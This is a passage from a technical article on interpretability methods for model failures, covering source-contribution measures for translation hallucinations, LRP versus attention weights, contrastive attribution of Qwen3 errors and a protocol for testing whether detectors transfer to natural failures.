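This result depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, both translations have a ratio of 1.0. At 1.5, the healthy translation has a ratio of 0 and the failed one still has 0.25, so the failed translation appears to use more of the source. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the largest difference between hallucinations and good translations, separately for each type of measurement. This is a reasonable way to look for a pattern, but it makes the difference look larger than it would be on new data. They could have avoided this by choosing the threshold on half of the pairs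 and measuring the difference on the other half.

*Source Contribution Staticity* measures how little the distribution over source tokens changes from step to step. The calculation cuts the output into consecutive segments of k tokens, averages the source contributions within each segment, and compares each segment's average with the next one by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

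If no contributions are negative, this similarity is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they share no tokens. The staticity sₖ is the average similarity over all pairs of adjacent segments.

With k = 1, each step is its own segment. In the healthy translation, the similarity between steps 1 and 2 is 0.16/0.52 ≈ 0.31. Between steps 2 and 3 it is 0.16/√(0.52 × 0.34) ≈ 0.38. The average is s₁ ≈ 0.34, while the failed translation has s₁ = 1.0. (The formula uses the raw contributions and not the shares, but this makes no difference here if the source contribution is the same at all three steps.)

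With k = 2, the first two healthy steps average to (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and the third step is left over. Xu and colleagues do not specify how they treated leftover steps. If the third step counts as a short segment, the similarity is 0.16/0.34 ≈ 0.47, and if it doesn't, there is no second segment to compare. With k = 3 there is only one segment. Each translation's score is the highest value across the three window sizes, so the healthy translation scores 0.34 or 0.47, and the failed one scores 1.0 either way.

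The longer windows help detect outputs that repeat in short loops. If a model kept alternating between the first two rows of the healthy column, neighbouring steps would have a similarity of only 0.31, but every two-step segment would have the same average, so s₂ would be 1.0. But averaging also smooths out real differences, and taking the highest value can raise the scores of good translations too.

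### Three hypotheses about hallucination

Xu and colleagues used these measures to test three hypotheses about what happens inside a translation model when it hallucinates. The *low source contribution* hypothesis is that the model relies too much on the words it has already produced and too little on the source. Voita and colleagues proposed it and connected it to *exposure bias*, which arises because a model always continues a correct translation in training but has to continue its own in use, including any errors.

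Voita and colleagues supported the connection by comparing training methods. Minimum risk training scores whole translations that the model generates, which avoids exposure bias, and earlier researchers had found that it reduces hallucinations. When they gave several models random sentences as prefixes, the model trained this way kept the highest source contribution. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the source contribution. These results fit the hypothesis, but the evidence is indirect because it relates the source contribution to training methods and not to particular hallucinations.

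Under the *local source contribution* hypothesis, a hallucinating model relies on a small subset of the source tokens throughout the translation. Lee and colleagues proposed this in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), after examining an older kind of network's attention during hallucinations they had provoked by inserting tokens. If the hypothesis is right, the High-Contribution Ratio should be lower in hallucinations.

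The *static source contribution* hypothesis is that, in hallucinations, the distribution of contributions over source tokens stays much the same from one output step to the next. Several researchers had noticed that attention stayed on the same source tokens in hallucinations and other poor translations, often on the full stop or the end-of-sentence token. Xu and colleagues generalised this observation to any source tokens. If they are right, staticity should be higher in hallucinations.

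The local and static hypotheses overlap. If one token receives most of the contribution on average, it must receive a large share at many individual steps, so a strongly local translation will also be fairly static. But a static translation need not be local. A model that gave each of four tokens a share of 0.25 at every step would be perfectly static, yet its High-Contribution Ratio at a threshold of 0.5 would be 1.0. Support for both hypotheses from the same translations is therefore weaker evidence than two independent findings. The low source contribution hypothesis is separate because it concerns how large the source contribution is, while the other two concern how it is spread over the source.

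### Results on the constructed failures

The low source contribution hypothesis failed on the English-Chinese pairs. Xu and colleagues found that the source contribution was slightly higher in hallucinations than in good translations, by about 0.1 for the three kinds of edit combined.

This doesn't mean that the model made better use of the source when it hallucinated. LRP has to distribute all of the relevance among the inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that under certain LRP rules even an input with no effect on the output can receive some relevance. A source token can also influence the output without contributing to its meaning.

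The end-of-sentence token was an obvious one to check because it carries little information about the source and earlier researchers had linked it to hallucination. Its share of the source contribution was no larger in hallucinations (10.8%) than in good translations (11.2%). Both shares were large, since an even split over 30 tokens would have given it about 3.3%.

The other two hypotheses did better. The table gives standardised mean differences, meaning the difference between the means for hallucinations and good translations, divided by the standard deviation. "Looping" means degenerated hallucinations, and "fluent" means all other hallucinations.

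| Measure | Attribution | Looping hallucinations | Fluent hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Contribution Ratio | LRP | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| High-Contribution Ratio | Attention weights | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Staticity | LRP | +3.16 | +2.16 |
| Staticity | Attention weights | +1.92 | −1.10 |

All eight differences were statistically significant at the 5% level. With LRP, hallucinations had a lower ratio and higher staticity than good translations in both groups, as the local and static hypotheses predict.

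The sizes are easier to judge as AUROCs. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, the two LRP differences for the ratio would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.77 and 0.79, and those for staticity to about 0.99 and 0.94. This conversion is only a rough guide because it assumes that the standard deviation describes the spread of the scores rather than of the differences within pairs, and Xu and colleagues do not specify which they used. Still, staticity is clearly the stronger of the two signs.

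The staticity result is more informative for fluent hallucinations than for looping ones, where high staticity may only reflect the repetition. In fluent hallucinations, the words keep changing while the contributions do not. In the example of the misspelled passage about elections, the contributions shift from one source token to another during the good translation but hardly change during the sentence about administrators.

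Xu and colleagues also found that hallucinations relied disproportionately on the beginning of the source, while good translations relied more on the end. They suggested that a model may use the end of the source to determine when to stop. The emphasis on the beginning also appeared after misspelling and title-casing, which affected random positions, so it probably wasn't just a side effect of inserting a token at the beginning.

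Without a perturbed control, the edits themselves may account for part of each difference. Misspelling alone could lower the High-Contribution Ratio. Suppose a misspelling splits the fourth word of the healthy example into four tokens that share its contribution equally. The source now has seven tokens, with normalised contributions of 2.1, 2.1, 1.4 and four times 0.35. Only three of the seven exceed 0.5, so the ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.43, although the model relies on each word as much as before.

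### Different ways of provoking failures give different patterns

Voita and colleagues had good reason to expect a low source contribution, because they saw one in their own experiment. They shuffled the French sentences in their evaluation data, giving each English sentence an unrelated French prefix, and attributed the model's most probable next word. The source contribution dropped sharply at every position, even after a prefix of a single random token.

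But they treated the drop itself as the sign of a "hallucination mode", without separately checking whether the predicted words were unfaithful to the source. The experiment therefore shows that a random prefix lowers the source contribution, but not whether a low source contribution indicates hallucination.

Ferrando and colleagues partly filled this gap, because their filter kept only translations that changed drastically. Their German-English model largely ignored the source in the hallucinations they provoked with an unknown-word token. They measured this with their own method, ALTI+, which works differently from LRP. It estimates how much each token's vector contributes to each vector in the next layer, based on how close the two are, and treats these contributions as edges in a graph of the network. It then multiplies the contributions along each path from an input token and adds up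 the products to get that token's influence.

| Study | How the researchers provoked failures | Attribution method | Source contribution | Spread over the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Random sentence as prefix | LRP | Much lower | Wider at each step |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Unknown-word token in the output | ALTI+ | Much lower | Not compared |
| Xu and colleagues | Edits to the source | LRP | About 0.1 higher | Narrower over the whole translation |

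The choice of attribution method is unlikely to explain the disagreement about the source contribution. LRP and ALTI+ both gave low values after edits to the output, while LRP with the same settings gave slightly higher values after edits to the source. The comparison is imperfect because the three studies used different languages and training data. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to apply both kinds of edit to one model and attribute all the results with one method.

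Edits to the output should lower the source contribution because the random prefix is fluent text about something else, and the model can continue it sensibly only by relying on it. After an edit to the source, the prefix consists of the model's own words, so the model has no such need to rely on it.

The studies also differ on concentration. Voita and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly the source contribution was spread at each step, with higher entropy meaning a more even spread. With random prefixes, the entropy was high and roughly constant across positions. Averaging over steps can only spread the contributions further, so these cases would not look local in the sense Xu and colleagues tested. They might still look static, since an even spread that never changes has high staticity, but Voita and colleagues did not measure staticity.

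A researcher with only the random-prefix results would probably build a detector that looks for a low source contribution. This detector would do worse than chance on the hallucinations in the English-Chinese pairs, where the source contribution was slightly higher. A researcher who tries several edits should therefore include at least one edit to the source and one to the output.

### Attention weights and LRP disagree

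On fluent hallucinations, attention weights gave the opposite result to LRP. Measured by attention weights, hallucinations relied on more of the source than good translations did (+0.51) and shifted more between source tokens (−1.10).

Attention weights can be used for attribution without extra computation, but they don't account for the length of the vectors they multiply. At each step, an attention mechanism multiplies each source position's vector by its weight and adds up the results, so a large weight on a very small vector has almost no effect. Suppose the end-of-sentence token has a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1, while a content word has a weight of 0.4 and a vector of length 2. The weighted vectors have lengths of 0.06 and 0.8, so the end-of-sentence token gets most of the attention but supplies only about 7% of the combined length.

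Ferrando and colleagues found something similar in real translation models. The end-of-sentence token attracted large attention weights but contributed almost nothing. The more attention it received, the more information came from the target prefix. The model seems to put attention on this token when it does not need the source.

This may explain the reversed signs. If a model attends to the end-of-sentence token at many steps of a good translation, the weights will look concentrated and static even though the model is working normally. Hallucinations in the English-Chinese pairs relied slightly less on the prefix, so the model may have attended to that token less often when it hallucinated. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the evidence about the end-of-sentence token comes from other models. The choice of threshold could also have affected the sign for the High-Contribution Ratio,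 as in the invented example, but the sign for staticity also reversed, and staticity has no threshold.

Ferrando and colleagues also compared attention weights with human judgements of which source words correspond to which words in the translation. The weights had an error rate of 47.7%, against 38.8% for their own measure of contribution. This is some evidence against attention weights, but they point out that an attribution can match human alignments without being faithful to the model, or be faithful without matching them. A hallucinating model may well rely on words that no human would align.

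LRP's clearer separation of hallucinations from good translations is also not enough reason to prefer it, because detection results can't show whether LRP gives a truer picture of the model. Attention weights separate fluent hallucinations from good translations too, by 1.10 standard deviations, but the fluent ones have lower staticity than good translations while looping ones have higher. Attention weights are therefore less useful for detection, since a rule that flags high staticity would catch looping hallucinations and tend to miss fluent ones.

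Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if the methods share their basic assumptions. They recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output score in terms of the same inputs, then comparing what each method counts as the absence of an input, and then measuring the approximation error in each. A researcher should report a real disagreement only if all of this matches. Attention weights fail the first check because they do not divide up any output score. Their conflict with LRP therefore does not refute the local and static hypotheses, but it does restrict those hypotheses to contributions as measured by LRP.

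### Stating the target, the baseline and the method

Two correct attributions of the same output can differ, because attributing a prediction always requires assumptions. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that a study should report. For a study of constructed failures, the most important items concern the target, the baseline and the method.

The *target* is the number that the attribution divides up. Voita and colleagues used the logit of the most probable next token. Beam search chooses between whole sequences, so the token in the translation is not always the most probable one at its step. Xu and colleagues' description of their method does not make clear which of the two tokens they attributed. ALTI+ stops at the model's last layer of vectors, before the model computes any logits, so it cannot explain why one word scored higher than another. The checklist also covers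 what counts as an input, which matters whenever misspellings break words into more tokens.

The *baseline* is the input that the attribution uses for comparison. Sarpong and Commey illustrate its effect with a model that multiplies two numbers, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, at the point (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the baseline, the integrated gradients method credits each input with 1/2. With (1, 0) as the baseline, only the second input has changed, so it gets all the credit. Both attributions are correct, but they measure the change from different starting points. The translation version of LRP uses the zero vector as the baseline in its straight-line approximation. This vector does not correspond to a missing word, and a model may never encounter it in practice, so it would be useful to know whether the pattern holds with a different baseline.

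The *method* includes its name and settings. For LRP, the settings are the values of α and β and the treatment of attention layers. The settings also include the pattern's threshold, window sizes and handling of leftover steps. If the method relies on random sampling, it must also include the number of samples and some measure of how much the scores vary between runs.

The checklist also asks for a sanity check, in which the researcher replaces the model's trained weights with random ones and attributes the same outputs again. If the attributions hardly change, they do not depend on what the model has learned. Sarpong and Commey list evidence that one version of LRP passes this check, but that version does not use the rule with α = 1 and β = 0. A researcher who wants to rely on staticity could repeat the check with that rule and see whether the difference between hallucinations and good translations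 disappears when the weights are random.

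## Collecting natural failures and attributing them

Natural failures take more preparation than constructed ones. They don't come with a matching successful case, so someone has to find or create one. If the output is long, someone also has to find where it went wrong before attributing anything. Some failures can't be prepared this way, and the ones that can may not represent the rest.

### Sampling hallucinations from ordinary translations

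Because hallucinations are rare, researchers use detectors to choose which translations people should label. For the German-English collection in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro and colleagues used several detectors, including quality-estimation systems, the translation model's confidence in its own output and two measures of unusual attention. For each detector, they took the 250 worst-scoring translations and another 250 at random from the worst 0.4% (about 5,000 translations).

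The collection contains only translations that scored badly on at least one detector. It therefore excludes hallucinations that every detector scored as normal, and its 2,048 correct translations are not typical of correct output. One detector looked for attention concentrated on the end-of-sentence token, and nearly all the translations it flagged were correct. A pattern based on concentrated attention would therefore probably separate failures from successes less well in this collection than in ordinary output.

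Many of the hallucinations also repeat the same sentences. The translators marked 118 translations as fully detached from the source, but these contain only 44 different sentences. The model translated both a German sentence about mobile phones and another about hotel rooms as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." If the model produces a stock sentence in much the same way each time, the 118 cases provide less evidence than 118 independent failures would.

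Two professional translators labelled the collection, and both labelled 400 of the same translations so that their agreement could be measured. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.89 for fully detached hallucinations and 0.86 for repetitive ones, but only 0.45 for "strongly detached" translations, which keep some link to the source. A researcher could run the transfer test with and without these borderline cases to see whether the result depends on them.

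*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) presents a broader collection from one multilingual model and 18 translation directions. The researchers used only natural translations because they thought conclusions from perturbed data might not carry over to natural ones. They picked some translations uniformly at random, some with a probability that rose as the detector scores got worse, and some because their scores were the worst. Their annotators also marked which words were hallucinated, so a researcher can attribute those words instead of averaging over the whole translation.

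*OTTAWA* (2024), a later study of hallucination detection, reports that the collection has 2,865 examples, or 145 to 197 per direction. Dale and colleagues found hallucinations in at least 3% of the translations in every direction. A direction close to that minimum would have only about five hallucinations, too few to test a pattern on. Dale and colleagues also discarded translations that were garbled or in the wrong language, which might have excluded the nonsensical translation of the German sentence in capitals.

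Dale and colleagues used several detectors for sampling, including the source contribution from ALTI+, which is itself an attribution score. Hallucinations with a low source contribution were more likely to enter the collection, so their share of it does not show how common they are among all hallucinations. The uniform part of the sample avoids this problem but contains fewer hallucinations. If the sampling probabilities are known, a researcher can also weight each example by the inverse of its probability, so that a translation with a 1% chance of selection counts a hundred times.

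The problem is worse when attributions supply the labels. Guerreiro and colleagues studied large multilingual models without human labels for natural hallucinations. They flagged a translation as detached if its ALTI+ source contribution fell below a cut-off, which they set at the lowest 0.02% of scores on text the models should handle well. They then removed candidates that other quality measures rated highly. This was a practical way to estimate hallucination rates across more than 100 translation directions. But because the method selects detached hallucinations for their low source contribution, using them to test the low source contribution hypothesis would be circular.

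It is safer to select failures by something unrelated to the attributions. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, took translations by large language models that people had already scored for quality. They checked by hand those scored between 0 and 10, and added translations with a perfect score of 100 as successes. A second model can also pre-select the sample. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), the language model Gemma 3 27B pre-selected outputs of vision-language models for the annotators. This keeps the attributions out of the selection, but the sample will tend to miss errors that the second model cannot recognise.

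Vasileva and Sim built a test set of 4,901 segments from the scored translations, and only 54 contained material that was not in the source. Most of the 54 were refusals or explanations. One model, given "1/3" to put into Japanese, replied that a numerical fraction needed no translation. A model that refuses to translate a swear word is still responding to the source, so there is little reason to expect the static attributions that Xu and colleagues found in older translation models. Vasileva and Sim also found a subtler kind of error, in which the model added a word or two that fitted the context. For example, a Dutch translation named North Korea as the owner of a missile programme where the English had only "its". The other 18 words may be correct, so averaging attributions over the sentence would probably hide whatever was unusual about the addition.

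### Comparing two outputs instead of two inputs

Tan and colleagues had no matched counterpart for each natural failure, so they compared two possible outputs for the same input. One of their prompts asked for an itinerary for a trip to Japan in Shakespearean style, without any commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from 2025, began "In the land of thy golden halls," breaking the rule after seven words. It could have kept to the rule at that point by writing "and" instead of the comma.

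The model computes each token's logit by multiplying its last hidden state h with a fixed vector w for that token and adding up the products. The attribution divides up the difference between the two logits:

Δℓ = ℓ(comma) − ℓ(and) = h · (w_comma − w_and).

Suppose h = (2, 1, 1), w_comma = (3, 1, 4) and w_and = (1, 2, 4). (The figures are invented, and real vectors have about a thousand entries or more.) The logits are 6 + 1 + 4 = 11 for the comma and 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 for "and", so Δℓ = 3 and the comma is about 20 times as probable. The third entry of h adds 4 to both logits, so it has no effect on the choice between the two tokens. An attribution of the comma's logit alone would still give that entry 4/11 of the credit.

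Tan and colleagues passed Δℓ back to the input tokens with AttnLRP, a version of LRP for Transformers. A positive score means that a token pushed towards the comma, and a negative score means that it pushed towards "and". In a model that follows the instruction, the word "commas" in the prompt should get a negative score. It clearly did in Qwen3-4B but not in the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, and Tan and colleagues classified the Qwen3-0.6B result as *underweighting* a relevant token.

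The classification is less clear than it seems, because in a separate comparison of attribution methods, AttnLRP gave high importance to "not allowed" and "commas" in the same example. Both descriptions can be correct if these words had large positive scores, meaning that the mention of commas made a comma more likely. In that case, the model responded to the instruction in the wrong direction, which is a different failure from ignoring it.

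### Finding the first wrong token

This approach needs a single wrong token to attribute, which Tan and colleagues defined as the earliest one at which the output leaves a correct path. Later errors may follow from the first, so attributing one of them would mostly show that the output was consistent with the earlier mistake.

Four large language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 Thinking) each proposed a token, and people checked the cases where at least two of them agreed. At least two models chose exactly the same token in 74.3% of cases on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 57.4% on EvalPlus, a programming test, and 56.0% on MATH. When tokens up to three positions apart counted as a match, agreement rose to 86.7–89.2%. People approved 86.4–97.3% of these looser matches, again allowing a difference of up to three tokens.

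These figures are far above chance, but the tolerance matters more for attribution than for finding roughly where an output went wrong. Three tokens before the comma, the model was choosing what follows "land of", and a logit difference at that point would have nothing to do with punctuation. The first wrong token can also be debatable. In this example, the comma is the first token to break the rule, but one could reasonably place the mistake at "In", because that word opened the kind of phrase that usually ends in a comma.

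Next, Tan and colleagues looked for a better token among the model's ten most probable tokens at that position. If none was suitable, they looked at the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that also failed, they chose a token by hand. Replacing the wrong token with the alternative had to restore a correct continuation. They also required Δℓ > 1, partly because rounding differences between ways of running the same model can shift the logit difference by up to about 0.5.

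### Most failures did not survive the selection

Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures from four standard benchmarks. The fourth, GAIA2, tests agents that use simulated apps such as calendars and messaging, and its inputs average more than 12,000 tokens. The failures are natural because nobody altered the questions to make these models fail. The table shows the two main reasons for excluding cases.

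| Benchmark | Model | Failures | No clear wrong token | No working alternative | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen3-0.6B | 265 | 0% | 67.3% | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Qwen3-4B | 300 | 5% | 68% | 17.0% |
| MATH | Qwen3-0.6B | 91 | 6.7% | 37.7% | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Qwen3-0.6B | 270 | 43.3% | 36.8% | 19.6% |

The remaining cases were outputs that never ended and near-ties between the two tokens. (The published percentages add up to slightly more than 100% for three of the benchmarks, so the breakdown is approximate.)

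The strict test is justified because, if the alternative does not lead to a correct answer, Δℓ compares two mistakes and its attribution does little to explain why the model failed. But the test keeps only failures that one different token would have repaired, so it excludes cases where the model cannot do the task at all and fails whichever token comes next.

The strict test makes the natural failures more like the constructed ones, because it keeps only cases where the model is known to be capable of the task. Every constructed failure meets this condition, since the model handled the input correctly before the edit. A pattern might therefore transfer well to the kept cases because they are near misses like the constructed failures, and still be absent from failures caused by a lack of knowledge or skill.

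Suppose a pattern appears in 80% of the kept IFEval failures, which make up 20.8% of all IFEval failures. Those cases are 0.8 × 20.8% ≈ 17% of the total. The pattern's overall frequency could then be anywhere from 17%, if none of the excluded failures has it, to 17% + 79% = 96%, if all of them do. The result would support a claim about failures that a single token can repair, but hardly any claim about IFEval failures in general.

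Outputs that never ended made up 17.3% of the IFEval failures. Many of them were presumably stuck in loops, like the degenerated hallucinations that showed the highest staticity in translation. Excluding them removes the natural failures most likely to show high staticity.

A researcher could reduce these problems by relaxing the strict test and reporting results with and without it. Tan and colleagues tried three other alternatives for each of 12 cases and found that, on average, 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same. So the exact choice of alternative may not matter much. However, these cases already had an alternative that worked, so the check does not cover cases in which none does.

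### What the attributions showed

Tan and colleagues examined the input tokens' scores by eye. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, these scores alone suggested an explanation for most of the kept failures. The most common pattern on all four benchmarks was underweighting relevant tokens. The other was overweighting irrelevant tokens, sometimes together with underweighting. In one EvalPlus problem, a function had to list the even digits between two numbers given in either order. Qwen3-0.6B started its loop at the first number instead of the smaller one, and the appearance of the first number's name in the prompt contributed much to that choice.

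When the input scores didn't explain a failure, they built an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are hidden states at each layer and position, and its edges show how much of the score passes from one to another. In one case, the model had repeated a request as instructed and should have gone on to a name in double angle brackets. Instead it wrote "First", a word from the instructions, with Δℓ = 5.25. In the graph, support for the brackets increased at layer 16, but several large contributions in later layers then favored "First". This is a useful description of where the preference built up, but nobody altered those layers to check that they caused the mistake.

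Many of the maths failures stayed unexplained even with a graph. In one, Qwen3-0.6B had calculated 1.0175²⁰ as far as "1.4" and then wrote 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. No word in the prompt could have indicated the right digit, so it makes sense that scores for input tokens are uninformative here. Tan and colleagues suggest attributing individual neurons instead of whole hidden states, but leave this to future work.

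They also looked for distinct types of failure in the structure of the graphs. For the 23 failures that the input scores had not explained, they traced how the score at the final position built up from layer to layer. A clustering algorithm divided these curves into groups of 13, 7 and 3. They then grouped the same failures by where the score came from, such as the context or the token that marks the start of the text. The two groupings agreed no better than chance (an adjusted Rand index of −0.004, where 1 means identical groups). A transfer test therefore can't take ready-made categories from these graphs, though with so few cases the analysis may have missed types that exist.

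Some regularities did appear across the 23 cases. For example, the largest changes in the score usually came between layers 20 and 26 of 28. But there were no graphs of successful outputs for comparison, so the same pattern may occur whenever the model produces a token, right or wrong.

The same gap affects the main finding. Tan and colleagues did not report how often Qwen3-0.6B gives a relevant word little weight when it answers correctly. The closest comparison is with the larger 1.7B and 4B models, which usually preferred the better token on the IFEval prompts where Qwen3-0.6B failed. Their scores for the instruction, the rest of the prompt and the answer so far were more negative.

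Much of that shift follows from the arithmetic. When a model prefers the better token, Δℓ is negative, so the scores that divide it up must be mostly negative too. This is only approximately true because AttnLRP does not keep the total strictly constant. The distribution of the change is more informative, and the instruction's share did go from slightly positive or zero to clearly negative. But a larger model differs in many ways besides its success on these prompts. Correct answers from Qwen3-0.6B on similar prompts would be a better comparison, with the attribution taken between the correct token and the most probable wrong one.

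### Masking and annotator agreement

To check that the scores reflected the model's behaviour, Tan and colleagues masked input tokens in 60 randomly chosen failures, starting with the highest score, until the wrong token was no longer the model's top choice. With AttnLRP, this took 1.7 tokens on average and worked in all 60 cases. A simpler gradient-based method took an average of 3.7 tokens and worked in 96.7% of cases. The wrong choices therefore did depend on tokens that AttnLRP ranked highly.

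Tan and colleagues called the success rate a "fix rate", but a model can move off one wrong token without getting the right answer. If masking "halls" made the model continue with a noun instead of a comma, the test would count a success even if the model put a comma after the noun. Reporting how often the better token ranked first would be more informative. They also did not report how many tokens they would have had to mask at random, and in the short IFEval prompts (54 tokens on average) even random masking might often change the next word.

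Masking is also a poor test of underweighting, because it removes tokens with high scores, and an underweighted token has a score that is too small. If the model ignored the word "commas", masking it should change nothing. A researcher could test for underweighting by strengthening the instruction, for instance by repeating it just before the answer, and checking whether the score of "commas" becomes negative in the cases where the comma disappears.

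The pattern labels depend on human judgement. Two annotators labelled each failure as underweighting, overweighting or both. At first they agreed on 38.9% of 18 IFEval cases, 40.0% of five MATH cases and 58.3% of 12 EvalPlus cases. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 83.3% of 24 EvalPlus cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 93%. There are no post-discussion figures for the other benchmarks.

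The initial agreement is very low for three categories. In a set of 20 IFEval cases, the final labels were 70% underweighting, 5% overweighting and 25% both. Two people who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on 0.70² + 0.05² + 0.25² ≈ 56% of cases. This comparison is rough, because the annotators may have used the categories in different proportions before their discussion, but it suggests that two people could not reliably identify underweighting in a heatmap without first agreeing on what to look for.

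A transfer test would need a numerical rule, such as a cut-off for the instruction's score relative to the rest of the prompt. The researcher could set this rule on constructed failures, because contrastive attribution also works for them. If an edited prompt makes the model write a comma where it had written "and", the original output supplies the better token without any search. Finding the better token would be harder in a translation, since the first difference between two outputs is often a harmless change of wording.

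## Testing the pattern on natural failures

A researcher who has attributions for both constructed and natural failures can test whether a rule built on the constructed ones also holds for the natural ones. The hard parts are deciding in advance what the rule includes and finding something to compare its score with.

### The protocol

A sound test has four steps:

1. Write down the complete rule before scoring any natural outputs. For staticity, this means the attribution method and its settings, the window sizes, the direction (high staticity signals a failure) and the cut-off.
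2. Apply the rule unchanged to natural failures and natural successes. The labels should come from people who have not seen the attributions.
3. Score the same outputs with simple baselines, such as random guessing, a count of repeated phrases, or the probability that the model gave its own output. If a baseline needs a cut-off, take that from the constructed data too.
4. Train a second detector on natural failures, using the same features, and test it on natural failures it has not seen.

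Comparing against the baselines shows whether attributions are worth computing, since counting repeated phrases takes almost no compute. The detector trained on natural failures helps explain a low score for the transferred rule. Suppose the rule has an AUROC of 0.60. If the natural detector reaches 0.90, the attributions contain plenty of information about natural failures, and the rule misses most of it. If it reaches only 0.62, the rule has transferred about as well as it could, but these attributions are nearly useless for finding natural failures.

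A researcher with a few hundred natural examples can divide them into five parts, train the detector on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. Near-copies have to stay in the same part. Otherwise the researcher could train the detector on the attributions for "The staff were very friendly and helpful" and then test it on a near-copy of that sentence.

### Sign, ranking and cut-off

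A pattern can pass a lenient version of this test but fail a strict one. The most lenient version checks only whether the average difference between failures and successes keeps its sign. Suppose natural hallucinations are more static than other translations by 0.3 standard deviations. With 111 hallucinations and 297 other translations, this difference would be statistically significant (p < 0.01). But if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is only 0.58, so the score would hardly help in judging whether a single translation is a hallucination.

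AUROC measures how often a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. It ignores the cut-off, so it can be high even when all the scores have shifted. If the cut-off from constructed data is 0.70, and natural successes score around 0.75 and natural failures around 0.90, the ranking may be almost perfect while the rule flags nearly everything. The strictest version of the test therefore keeps the cut-off from constructed data and measures *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that are failures, and *recall*, the share of failures that the rule flags.

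Refitting a rule's weights on natural failures weakens the claim further. Suppose a rule adds up staticity and the contribution of the first source token, with weights of 2 and 1. If refitting changes the weights to 0.2 and 3, the constructed failures helped to identify useful features but gave a poor idea of how to combine them. That is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that the rule transfers. A middle option is to refit the weights on new constructed failures for each model, without using natural labels.

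### The detector that Xu and colleagues built

Xu and colleagues took this middle approach. Their detector is a neural network with one hidden layer and fewer than 400 parameters. Its inputs are the normalised contributions of the first few and last few source tokens, and the staticity for a range of window sizes. The inputs do not include the High-Contribution Ratio, so the threshold they had tuned for it did not affect the test.

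They constructed failures as before, but with source sentences of 20 to 60 tokens instead of exactly 30. This gave about 1,000 training examples and 200 validation examples, roughly half of them hallucinations. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points and kept the one with the best validation score. To save computing time, they cut sources off at 40 tokens and traced contributions only through the ten most recent output tokens.

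The exact number of features is unclear. The paper reports nine inputs, but it considers only even numbers of staticity windows and equal numbers of first and last tokens, so the total should be even.

They had used only English-Chinese pairs to find the patterns, but tested them on German-English pairs too. The table shows where each part of the detector came from.

| Part | English-Chinese test | German-English test |
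|---|---|---|
| Choice of features | English-Chinese constructed failures | English-Chinese constructed failures |
| Weights | English-Chinese constructed failures | German-English constructed failures |
| Cut-off on the network's output | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Natural text | TED talks | European Union legislation |

The German-English test shows whether the same features work for another language pair after the network is refitted on that pair's constructed failures. Running the English-Chinese network unchanged on German-English attributions would have been a stricter test, but the paper does not report one.

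### The natural test sets

For each language pair, Xu and colleagues selected around 200 translations with low BLEU scores, 50 with low scores from COMET (a neural measure of translation quality) and 50 whose meaning looked far from the source's according to LASER, a model that represents sentences from many languages in a shared space. They added 50 random translations. These rounded figures add up to less than the final totals. Three bilingual annotators gave each translation one of five labels.

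| Label | English-Chinese | German-English |
|---|---|---|
| Detached hallucination | 111 | 189 |
| Faithful | 154 | 153 |
| Incomplete | 80 | 17 |
| A few unfaithful phrases | 58 | 31 |
| Incomprehensible, but most phrases match the source | 5 | 33 |
| Total | 408 | 423 |

Hallucinations make up 27% of the English-Chinese set and 45% of the German-English one. Agreement between annotators on whether a translation was a hallucination was 0.64 for English-Chinese and 0.77 for German-English, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

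This test is in one respect harder than the one on constructed data, where the detector only had to separate disastrous translations from very good ones. Here, almost half of the English-Chinese translations that count as non-hallucinations have some other serious fault.

### Results

Xu and colleagues compared their detector with an otherwise identical one that used attention weights, and with several alternatives. One counted repeated phrases, and another used the translation model's probability. Two others were COMET-QE, which estimates translation quality without a reference translation, and LASER, which measures similarity of meaning. All of these took their settings from the constructed data. They instead trained XLM-R, a large multilingual language model, on about 300,000 synthetic examples, such as source sentences paired with unrelated translations.

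| Detector | German-English: precision | Recall | AUROC | English-Chinese: precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated phrases | 49.1% | 59.3% | – | 63.2% | 71.2% | – |
| Model's probability | 33.3% | 3.4% | 0.377 | 35.4% | 91.9% | 0.498 |
| COMET-QE | 72.2% | 71.4% | 0.824 | 32.4% | 99.1% | 0.894 |
| LASER | 81.6% | 54.0% | 0.895 | 54.6% | 64.0% | 0.753 |
| XLM-R | 91.3% | 21.0% | 0.456 | 94.9% | 83.2% | 0.933 |
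| Attention weights | 54.3% | 89.0% | 0.701 | 36.0% | 71.0% | 0.686 |
| LRP | 87.3% | 76.2% | 0.914 | 87.5% | 85.6% | 0.965 |

The LRP detector found about 144 of the 189 German-English hallucinations with about 21 false alarms, and about 95 of the 111 English-Chinese ones with about 14 false alarms. It used no natural labels, and its cut-off was unchanged. This is good evidence that the pattern predicts natural failures, not just that an average difference keeps its sign.

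COMET-QE still ranked the English-Chinese translations well, with an AUROC of 0.894, but its cut-off from constructed data did not transfer. At that cut-off, it flagged about 340 of the 408.

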